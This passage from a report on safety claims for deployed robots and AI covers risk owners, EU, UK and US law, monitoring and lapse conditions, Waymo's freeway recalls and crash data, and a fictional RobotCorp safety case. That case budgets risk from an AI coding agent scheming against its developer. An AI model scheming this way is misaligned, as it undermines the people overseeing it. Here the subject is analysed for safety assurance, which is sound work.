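If the operator considered only the most likely injury, the risk would be low and the site director could sign for it. But the small chance of a death makes the risk serious, so under a similar system someone more senior, such as the company's operations director, would decide whether to accept it. The operations director would then be the accountable owner, and could still authorise the shift manager to stop the robot at any time.

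The provider should also name a senior owner of its own, for the risk across its whole fleet. For 1,000 identical robots in similar aisles, the same calculation gives 0.5 expected deaths over ten years, up from 0.0005 for one robot. A fatal accident somewhere in the fleet would then be "occasional", and the risk would be high. Each of 1,000 site owners could reasonably accept a small risk while nobody considered the total. Only the provider sees the whole fleet, and a fault in one model version could affect all of it on the same day.

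MIL-STD-882E also gives the people exposed a role, through a user representative who must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For a test, this is the command responsible for the people at risk. The representative must be of equivalent rank to the person accepting the risk, since a junior officer might find it hard to object. A warehouse could give a similar power to an elected safety representative and to a director of the cleaning company. The comparison isn't exact, because a command's agreement is not the same as its soldiers' agreement.

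According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, acceptance in this system is valid for a given configuration, operating parameters and environment, and the same hazard may need several acceptances if the risk rises. The standard also requires the government to keep a record of the accepted configuration for the life of the system. The warehouse operator could likewise keep the list of serial numbers, settings and checksums it has already made.

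The main weakness is that a small change in wording can change who has to sign. If an engineer moved the chance of death from "remote" to "improbable", the risk would fall from serious to medium, and the site director could accept it. The person who wants the robot to start should therefore not choose the category. Under MIL-STD-882E, numerical data are preferable to descriptions where good data exist, and numbers make such changes easier to notice.

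The standard may change. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 version as the latest. A 2024 presentation published by NDIA describes a working group that would recommend whether to revise it, replace parts of it, or cancel it in favour of a civilian standard.

### The law in December 2026

No EU, UK or US law appears to require an owner for a deployment claim in exactly this form. Existing laws divide the duties between manufacturers and employers, and several of the dates in those laws have recently changed.

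| Law | Who has the main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, which may be the integrator | Applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive |
| AI requirements for EU machinery | The manufacturer | The Commission still has to make them apply, by 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Main duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
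| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Employers, and suppliers of work equipment | In force |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act 1970 | Employers | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that answers for the self-driving system | The government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |

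Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must assess and reduce risks in much the same order as under ISO 12100, and tell users which risks remain. An integrator that combines the arm, base and conveyor into one machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine. An operator that combines them for its own use also takes on these duties, and anyone who later modifies a machine can take on similar ones.

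The AI Act once seemed likely to add duties for both providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text with the latest changes marked. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risk until the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

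In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply directly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that manufacturers could otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

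The European Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect a list of provisions from the AI Act. The list includes Article 9, so the manufacturer's duty to reach an acceptable residual risk should still apply. It omits Article 26, so the operator of a high-risk AI machine will have no equivalent deployer duties under these rules unless the Commission goes further than required. If the robot's software also scored the pickers' performance, that function could count as a stand-alone high-risk system, and the operator would then have Article 26 duties for it from December 2027.

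It is also uncertain whether the aisle robot's model would count as high-risk. The new definition of a safety component covers parts whose purpose is to prevent harm and parts whose failure endangers people. The scanner clearly fits the first description, while the model might fit only the second, if its mistakes can send the robot towards someone. Even then, a machine's AI is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess it.

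Whatever happens to Article 26, the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and hiring outside experts doesn't remove that responsibility. For the operator, the directive is closer to a rule on who owns the risk than anything in the AI Act.

In Britain, employers have to protect their employees, and other people affected by their work, such as cleaners employed by another company, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE enforces these duties. If an employer is prosecuted, it has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a written record of the measures it rejected, with their costs, could be valuable. Directors and managers can also be personally guilty if the employer commits an offence with their consent or through their neglect.

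American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, although its general rules on guarding machines still apply. To enforce the general duty, its inspectors have to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. This is easier to show for a familiar hazard, such as a trapped hand, than for strange behaviour that a learned model shows for the first time. An owner who has signed a list of residual risks would find it hard to argue that nobody had recognised them.

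The UK's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to requiring a named owner. Before a car can legally drive itself under the Act, a company called an authorised self-driving entity has to take general responsibility for how it drives. That company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should also be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act covers roads and other public places, so it doesn't apply to warehouse aisles, but a warehouse operator could use its test of whether an owner has the means to meet its obligations.

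### Objections to naming one owner

A named owner could become a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people wrongly blame a human who had little control over an automated system. That person takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused heavily on the operators and pilots.

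A later case partly fits the pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety risk assessments and its poor oversight of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself for hours and being ready to act within seconds.

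The named risk owner should be the person who makes the decision, not whoever is standing closest to the robot. A shift worker with a stop button shouldn't own the risk. Stanford Law School warns that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervening is practically impossible. The Automated Vehicles Act gives comparable protection to the person in the driving seat, who generally can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself.

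This answers Elish's concern only if the owner has real power over the robot's use. A company could name a site director as owner but tie the director's bonus to the number of totes moved and make it known that the last person who stopped the robot was punished. Before signing, an owner should have a written right to stop the robot without permission, a budget for repairs, and a record of any advice that head office rejected. Staff can later check how often the owner has used that right. An owner who hasn't stopped the robot in two years, despite several near misses, may not have the authority the document describes.

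Another objection is that accidents often have several causes, so singling out the operator seems arbitrary. For example, a robot might hit someone because the provider's update made it take corners more tightly, the integrator set the protected zone slightly too small, and a picker left a pallet by the corner. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the accident.

Because the operator agreed in advance to answer for the risk, it owns that risk whether or not it caused the accident, and can answer for it while investigators work out what went wrong. Similarly, under a 2018 British act on self-driving cars, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. EU product liability law also lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which can then settle the shares among themselves.

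Naming one owner could make the others careless. An integrator that knows the operator will answer for everything may spend less time on the protected zone. This is a reason to keep the provider's and integrator's own legal duties, and to make them pay for faults they could have prevented. A single owner is still useful because somebody has to decide whether the robot runs tomorrow, and three companies that each control one cause of the risk may take weeks to agree.

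The hardest objection is that it is unclear how much care is enough. In negligence cases, courts judge whether someone acted as a reasonable person would have. They have more than a century of experience with drivers and factory guards, but no settled standard for how much testing a learned controller needs, or which of its mistakes a careful company should foresee. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour its makers and operators can't predict.

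The owner can answer for the decision to run the robot without predicting each movement, just as someone who keeps a large dog can choose a fence and a lead without predicting every bite. The warehouse operator knows that the model will sometimes steer the robot toward someone, and has an estimate of how often. It can also rely on well-established engineering practice for stopping distances, guards and protected zones. An owner who followed that practice, and recorded why the remaining risk seemed acceptable, would be in a much stronger position in court than one who trusted the supplier's demonstration.

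Under strict product liability, injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective. The EU directive defines a defective product as one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. What people are entitled to expect of a learned controller is also unsettled, although the directive lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

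The gap is widest for harm that no conventional safeguard would catch. For example, the robot might gently place a heavy tote on the edge of a high shelf with nobody nearby, and the tote might fall on a picker an hour later. The scanner and brakes would have worked as designed, and no standard yet sets a limit on how often a learned model may misjudge a shelf. Until one does, the owner can limit the robot to the lower shelves.

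## When the claim lapses

Suppose the operations director signs the claim for aisle 7 in January. The robot is parked during cleaning, and the upper bound on its contacts with pickers is 0.05 a year. By June nobody has edited the document, but the robot runs a new model, its brakes have worn and the aisle is busier. The bound may now be wrong, because it describes conditions in January.

A claim lapses when people should stop relying on it, either because it has become false or because the operator no longer has grounds for believing it. For example, a new model might make the robot safer, but the pilot data came from the old model, so they no longer show how often this robot heads for people. Until someone checks, the operator can't tell which has happened and should treat the claim as lapsed either way.

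The conditions of validity should be as easy to check as the limits of the site envelope, so "any change in the model's checksum" is better than "any material change".

### How a true claim becomes false

The model, its prompt or its map can change while the robot looks the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes changes to cloud services among those that can end a claim. These are easy to miss because the provider could replace any part of the model that runs on its servers without changing a checksum on the robot. The contract should require the provider to report the version on its servers too. A robot that keeps learning at work is harder to deal with, since its model may differ from day to day. According to the survey, such learning can improve performance while weakening limits that engineers have already validated.

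Hardware wears out, and replacement parts may not behave like the originals. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.40 metres of clear floor to stop, including its safety margin, or about 0.48 metres if worn brakes halve its deceleration. A new scanner of the same model can cause trouble if the technician mounts it at a slightly different angle, because a tilt of 2 degrees moves the beam up or down by about 10 centimetres 3 metres away.

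The site and the workforce change as well. If the pickers cross 54 times a day instead of 36, the bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.08 contacts a year, even if each crossing is as safe as before. Pickers also get used to the robot, and those who waited for it to pass in January may step in front of it by June because they have learned that it always stops. They have all done the training, so the operator would find nothing wrong in its records.

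New evidence can show that the claim was already false when the director signed it. For example, the staged stops may have used a dummy in a high-visibility vest, and another warehouse may later report that the scanner sometimes misses people in black coats. A contact in the aisle would also be evidence. If the bound were correct, the chance of any contact in the first six months would be at most about 1 in 40, so a single contact in that period is a good reason to reopen the case.

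### From an indicator to a decision

Monitoring helps only if someone has decided beforehand what to do about the result. For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for the assumption, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the matter. With invented thresholds, four indicators for the aisle might be:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who resolves it |
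|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot runs the approved model | Checksums and server version, at every start | Any difference | Does not start | Integrator |
| The brakes work as tested | Stopping distance, at every stop | Any stop 10% longer than in the tests | Parks after the current tote | Maintenance contractor |
| Pickers cross about 36 times a day | People counter, every week | Average above 40 | Works only in quiet hours from the next day | Shift manager |
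| The robot rarely heads for people | Overhead video, every week | Five times in a week | Half speed from the same day | Operations director |

A lower threshold catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. In the pilot, the robot headed for a picker 16 times in 12 working weeks, or about 1.3 times a week. At that rate, a threshold of five in a week would cause a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the true rate tripled, the operator would have a 60% chance of noticing within two weeks. A threshold of four would raise that chance to 81% but would also cause about two false alarms a year.

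Gradual changes may never cross a threshold on any one day, so the survey suggests watching for trends such as repeated replanning, weaker grasps, or staff stepping in more often. The monitors can fail too, for example when a camera loses its connection and the weekly count falls to zero. The operator should treat missing data as a reason to restrict the robot, and the scanner must be able to stop the robot without any remote service. Relying on the model to report its own uncertainty would also be unwise, since *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature.

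The response should match the danger. The robot might slow down, work only in quiet hours, hand over to a person, or stop. In a handover, the person needs to know what the robot is doing, what has gone wrong, which actions are available and how much time is left. The record should show when the person took control, because otherwise the person and the robot may each leave control to the other.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that, after an incident, staff first make people safe and then preserve the evidence. They should then find and correct the technical and organisational causes, test the correction, and obtain renewed authority before the robot returns to work. In the aisle, the shift manager can park the robot in seconds, but the operations director must make a new decision before it restarts under a changed claim.

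### When stopping is dangerous

An immediate stop is usually right for a wheeled robot driving towards someone, but it can be wrong for a machine that is balancing, supporting a person, or holding something dangerous.

For example, suppose the aisle robot is lifting a 12-kilogram tote at a height of 1 metre when a fault cuts the power and its gripper opens. The tote would hit the floor, or somebody's foot, with about 118 joules of energy. The robot itself, with an effective mass of 150 kilograms and moving at 0.5 metres per second, has only about 19 joules of kinetic energy. It would be safer for the base to brake while the arms keep their grip and lower the tote, so the arms need power, or brakes that hold without it.

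Engineers call the safest state a machine can reach in its situation a minimum-risk condition. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives examples such as stable support, a controlled retreat, unloading, and transfer to a human. California has a rule of this kind for driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a car already inside an area closed for an emergency must leave it, because a parked car could block a fire engine.

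Moving can also be dangerous. In a case from Yang and colleagues' survey, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The operator therefore has to choose and test a response for each activity, including lifting, driving and waiting.

### A new model in the aisle

Suppose the provider gives 30 days' notice of a new model that grasps totes faster. The operator can reuse much of the existing evidence, because it concerns parts of the system that the update doesn't change.

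| Evidence | What it depends on | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 staged stops | Scanner, brakes, speed and load | Still applies if the motor controller, and not the model, limits the speed; repeat a sample |
| Calculated force of a contact | Speed, mass and padding | Still applies on the same condition |
| Record of when pickers cross | Shifts and walking routes | Still applies, unless faster work changes the routine |
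| Video of how often the robot heads for people | The model | Repeat |
| Tests of approved totes and prompts | The model | Repeat |

A sample of 300 stops would take ten hours. It would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 stop in 100, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects 1 in 2,000. So the sample can rule out frequent faults with reasonable confidence, but the claim still relies on the original 6,000 stops and on the argument that the update doesn't affect them. Engineers can check part of that argument by comparing the new model's speeds, loads and angles of approach with those in the original tests.

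The next step is a trial among people. If the new model headed for someone at every crossing, the 720 crossings in 20 working days could cause up to 720 × 0.0005 = 0.36 contacts. The operator should first run the model in an empty aisle with a dummy, and then start the trial at half speed with a supervisor.

Suppose the robot heads for a picker in 5 of the 720 crossings. That is slightly less often than before, at 0.69% compared with 0.74%. But the trial was shorter, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is higher, at about 1.5%. The bound on contacts becomes:

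> 9,000 × 0.0146 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.07 a year

The provider has to explain what it changed and share its test results. The integrator works out which evidence the change affects, and the operator runs the trial. The operations director then decides whether to accept 0.07, pay for a longer trial, or keep the old model. Going back to the old model restores the old claim only if the map, firmware and settings also match the old record. Ando counts successful rollbacks as deployment evidence partly because a robot that can't return to a known version leaves the owner with fewer choices.

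### Substantial modification

The EU Machinery Regulation has its own test for when a changed machine needs a new conformity assessment. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service. The change must also meet all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
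- it requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity. The regulation exempts people who modify a machine for their own non-professional use.

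Suppose the operator's engineers fit longer arms and have to connect a second scanner to the stopping system. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the operator answerable as the manufacturer. The provider's planned model update would not be a substantial modification, so the provider would remain the manufacturer.

The legal test for a substantial modification covers far fewer changes than the conditions of a deployment claim. If a shift manager rewrites the prompt and the robot heads for people twice as often, the claim has lapsed, but the change may not count as a substantial modification if it doesn't call for a new guard or stronger parts. A busier aisle can also make the claim lapse, though it doesn't modify the machine at all. An operator who rechecks only after substantial modifications would miss most of these changes.

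### Waymo leaves the freeways

In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to withdraw its cars from one kind of road because of a problem that had begun in April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator that six of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix that month. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

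Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after each set of events. The company began installing new software on 16 June that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down inside them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

It did not solve the problem. In early November, three Waymo cars drove onto a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

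California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. The agency told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It remains in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

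The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. A spokesperson said the company had extended the pause voluntarily while it evaluated performance (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on city streets continued, and Potter reports that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

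On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The recall for closed freeway lanes covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. The other recall concerned officers directing traffic at junctions. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, so the cars could keep working at junctions.

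In effect, the DMV and Waymo removed freeways from the scope of the deployment claim and left city streets in it. This makes sense only if the fault matters much less in the city, where workers also close lanes with cones. Lower speed is one reason to think it does, since a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. If an investigation found that the cars also ignored cones on city streets, the city part of the claim would need the same scrutiny.

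Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to accept after 13 episodes in April and May and another 11 since October. The counts can't show whether the June software helped, because they leave out how many construction zones the cars passed safely. Waymo also cites an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries, compared with human drivers. A good average over all roads doesn't rule out a serious weakness in construction zones, where road workers are exposed to it.

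Other Waymo recalls show the value of narrowing a claim and the danger of trusting a repair too soon. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 driving systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water, and Waymo again restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on a fix. In December 2025, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received new software. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether that update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. An owner who approves a repair should therefore keep the indicator that revealed the fault and check it more often for a while.

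### How often to update

Updates can make a robot safer, and refusing them all would leave known faults in place. But checking each one takes time. If the provider releases a model every month, a 60-day pilot of one model would still be running when the next two arrived. Even a 20-day trial of each model would keep the aisle in testing most of the time.

Installing every update unchecked could be worse, even if most of them help. Suppose nine updates in ten reduce expected contacts by 0.02 a year, and the tenth adds 0.5. The average effect of an update is:

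> 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.032 contacts a year

If a recheck caught four in five of the bad updates, updates would reduce expected contacts by an average of 0.008. Delaying a good update by six months would add only 0.01 expected contacts, so the operator could reasonably combine ordinary updates and install them twice a year.

When a dangerous fault needs an urgent fix that nobody has tested yet, the operator can restrict the robot until the tests are finished, as Waymo did in May. If attackers already know about a security flaw, it may be better to install the fix at once and run the robot at low speed, away from people, while testing continues.

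Approval can take much longer than testing. In January 2026, Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of California and in a new type of vehicle, the Ojai. The state commission that regulates passenger services approved the updated safety plan in August, more than six months later (CPUC, 2026). A process that slow might be acceptable for a new vehicle, but it would work poorly for software that is updated monthly.

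*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes limiting what people must recheck by linking each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. A minor change might need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour, or to people's exposure to hazards, might require a new evaluation of the whole system. Ando proposes a standard test phase to check whether a new model, prompt, map, skill library or safety monitor preserves competence, timing and safety. Ando would also measure how much of the system these tests cover and whether the assurance case is up to date. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* lists revalidation that accounts for the robot's body as a research direction.

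These proposals are sensible, but they don't yet give the operator a tested rule for deciding which checks to skip. Changes to a neural network are particularly hard to classify as minor. A little extra training on transparent totes could alter how the robot moves around people, and engineers usually can't tell this from the changed weights. It is safer to ask how much the claim relies on the part that changed.

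Better safeguards would therefore reduce the checking that updates need. If stops failed in no more than 1 in 100,000 cases, even a model that headed for a picker at every crossing would cause at most 0.09 contacts a year. The operator could then accept many updates after checking only that the robot still stops as before. But showing such a low failure rate by testing alone would take 300,000 staged stops without a failure, or 10,000 hours at one every two minutes. That would make sense only for a provider that could use the result at many sites.

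## Published claims tested against the definition

Suppose the provider's brochure for the aisle robot contains this sentence:

> The robot is certified safe for work near people.

The operator's own claim, with all six parts filled in, might read:

> This claim covers one two-armed robot moving closed grey totes of up to 12 kilograms in aisle 7 during the day shift. An attached record lists its serial numbers, model version, prompts, map and scanner settings. Staff park it while cleaners work. The claim assumes about 9,000 crossings a year by 30 trained pickers, dry concrete, sound brakes, and a scanner with a clear view of everyone who crosses. With at least 90% confidence, the robot will strike pickers with more than the permitted force no more than 0.05 times a year on average, counting all 30 together. About one strike in four would break a bone, and one in 1,000 might kill. The evidence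 is a 60-day pilot on video and 6,000 staged stops without a failure, and the safety case explains how they support the estimate. The estimate excludes trapped hands, people pinned against racks, falls, misuse and cyberattacks. The operations director accepts this risk, answers for it, and can restrict or stop the robot. The claim lapses if anyone changes the configuration, if stopping distances grow by 10%, if crossings average more than 40 a day in any week, if the robot heads for pickers five times in a week, or if it strikes anyone.

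The brochure's sentence may be true, and a certificate to a real standard may lie behind it. People can still ask questions about it, but they have nothing to check the answers against. Removing any one part of the longer claim would cause the same problem for somebody:

| Missing part | A question that would have no clear answer |
|---|---|
| Configuration and site | Investigator: was the robot that hit this picker running the model that the operator tested? |
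| Assumptions | Picker: a pallet has stood at the corner since Monday, so can the scanner still see me? |
| Residual risk | Insurer: at £20,000 a claim, should we expect to pay more than £1,000 a year? |
| Evidence and argument | Investigator: did any of the 6,000 staged stops use a dummy in dark clothes? |
| Owner | Picker: who decided that this robot could run, and who can stop it? |
| Conditions of validity | Insurer: crossings reached 54 a day in June, so why was the robot still running? |

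The picker's question about the pallet could prevent an injury. A picker who knows that the scanner needs a clear view can report the pallet and walk around it carefully, while one who has heard only that the robot is certified safe might step out from behind the pallet.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel at a vehicle engineering congress. The panel noted that standards bodies, regulators, insurers and business customers want to know what evidence shows that a system is ready and who remains accountable when it makes decisions.

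### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers over the 271.3 million miles the taxis drove up to June 2026 in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The taxis had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even with a count as small as three, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the top of the 95% range for the taxis is about nine crashes, far below 58.

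The human figures come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the taxis would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The reduction varies a lot by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that gap comes from the human drivers:

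| | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |

The taxis' own rate is only about 30% higher in Los Angeles. The 0.86 is a better measure of how much risk a taxi adds to a street there, because the percentage also depends on how badly other people drive.

The average also covers very different kinds of crash. Crashes with injuries fell by 96% at junctions and by 93% for pedestrians, but by only 48% for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end crashes may include many in which a human driver hit a taxi.

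The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo's taxis have driven few miles on freeways. It therefore can't show how often they enter closed freeway lanes. Analysts have also pointed out that the taxis keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its taxis haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The main weakness of the data as support for a deployment claim is that they combine many versions of the software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 5 million miles, it would cause about three extra crashes and raise the overall rate by less than 2%. The data are strong evidence that the service has been safer than human drivers on average, but they can't show that the current version is. Waymo doesn't use them for that purpose and says it decides whether a version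 is "safe enough" through its safety case and release process.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has not made its safety case public, but *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how the company constructs it. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call the work "a methods paper, not a results paper". The safety case's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, which they break down into hazards from the vehicle's design, from how it drives, and from running the service.

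*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software. One compares predicted crash rates, by severity, with those of human drivers. Another tests how well the software avoids crashes that other people start. In that test, Waymo can compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, a more demanding comparison than the average driver. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, cars that stop in bad places, and monitoring on the road.

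Senior staff weigh the twelve results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks in a fully quantitative way. Specialists report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the release and remains accountable for the process.

The board also decides how Waymo will use the new version. It can exclude dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total miles, and divide those miles among cities. Capping the miles limits the expected harm. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, for example, a cap of 10 million miles would mean about seven expected injury crashes.

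Waymo's release approval is close to a deployment claim, because its board approves a particular configuration for particular places and can restrict it. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that crash data then show whether the company's predictions were right. But the paper leaves out the targets that a release has to meet, so outsiders know that Waymo compares the remaining risk with a limit without knowing what the limit is.

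### A humanoid on a car production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz. It is impressive that this took place on real production lines. The 96% figure measures how often the robot completed its task.

Success at one task may be a poor predictor of success at another. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced an earlier version as its first model able to control a humanoid's whole body. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, with five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% of the time at screwing one in. It succeeded at a task with a dustpan 32% of the time.

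The uncertainty in a 96% success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 80% to nearly 100%, compared with about 95% to 97% for 960 successes in 1,000. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* accepts company announcements as evidence that a system exists and of what the company's own tests found, but warns that they often lack complete denominators, fair comparisons and independent replication.

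As with the aisle robot, even an exact success rate would not put an upper bound on the risk to people. The humanoid could hit a worker with its elbow on the way to packing a part correctly, and the attempt would still count as a success.

A factory manager would be wrong to treat Google DeepMind's figure as a safety result, though Google DeepMind is not to blame for this, since the figure measures something else. The panel that Li, Schmitt and colleagues describe recommended treating a successful prototype and readiness for deployment as separate milestones.

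### The RobotCorp case

The RobotCorp case of August 2026 concerns a fictional company but is unusually detailed for a public safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes how a small team developed it over 12 weeks to test a way of checking whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of their software. The case covers the agent and includes the robots as a way for bad code to hurt someone.

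The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team divides this limit among harm from human malice, harm from the agent's mistakes, and harm from scheming by the agent:

> 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The claim is precise enough for a reader to find faults in it. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finance software. The draft allocates the full limit of 1 in 40,000 to the robots' software, so the total would exceed the limit unless RobotCorp's systems added no risk. The team says it hasn't yet decided how to divide the limit between the two.

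The definition of unacceptable harm is also open to challenge. It covers a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products. It would leave out an accident in which a single worker loses a hand. It counts harm across all the products together, so an operator who buys one robot couldn't use it to calculate the risk at one site.

The team acknowledges many weaknesses, including that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Much of the evidence is still "to be gathered", and the team judges the case too immature to produce the statements of confidence and residual doubt that Assurance 2.0 would require. It therefore changed the decision so that RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to pay for more safety work, and someone would decide about deployment later. This is a sensible use of an unfinished case, because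 stopping a project is much easier to reverse than an injury.

The conditions of validity are the best part. The claim applies to a particular model version, the software around it, and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product until it passes new checks.

Under the method, the decision-maker also writes down what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. One proposed test is to plant an error in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker finds it. The team hasn't tried these tests yet, but the operations director could take a similar one before signing for aisle 7. A colleague could change "clear view in all but 9 crossings a year" to "all but 900" and see whether the director objects.

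### Nuclear sites

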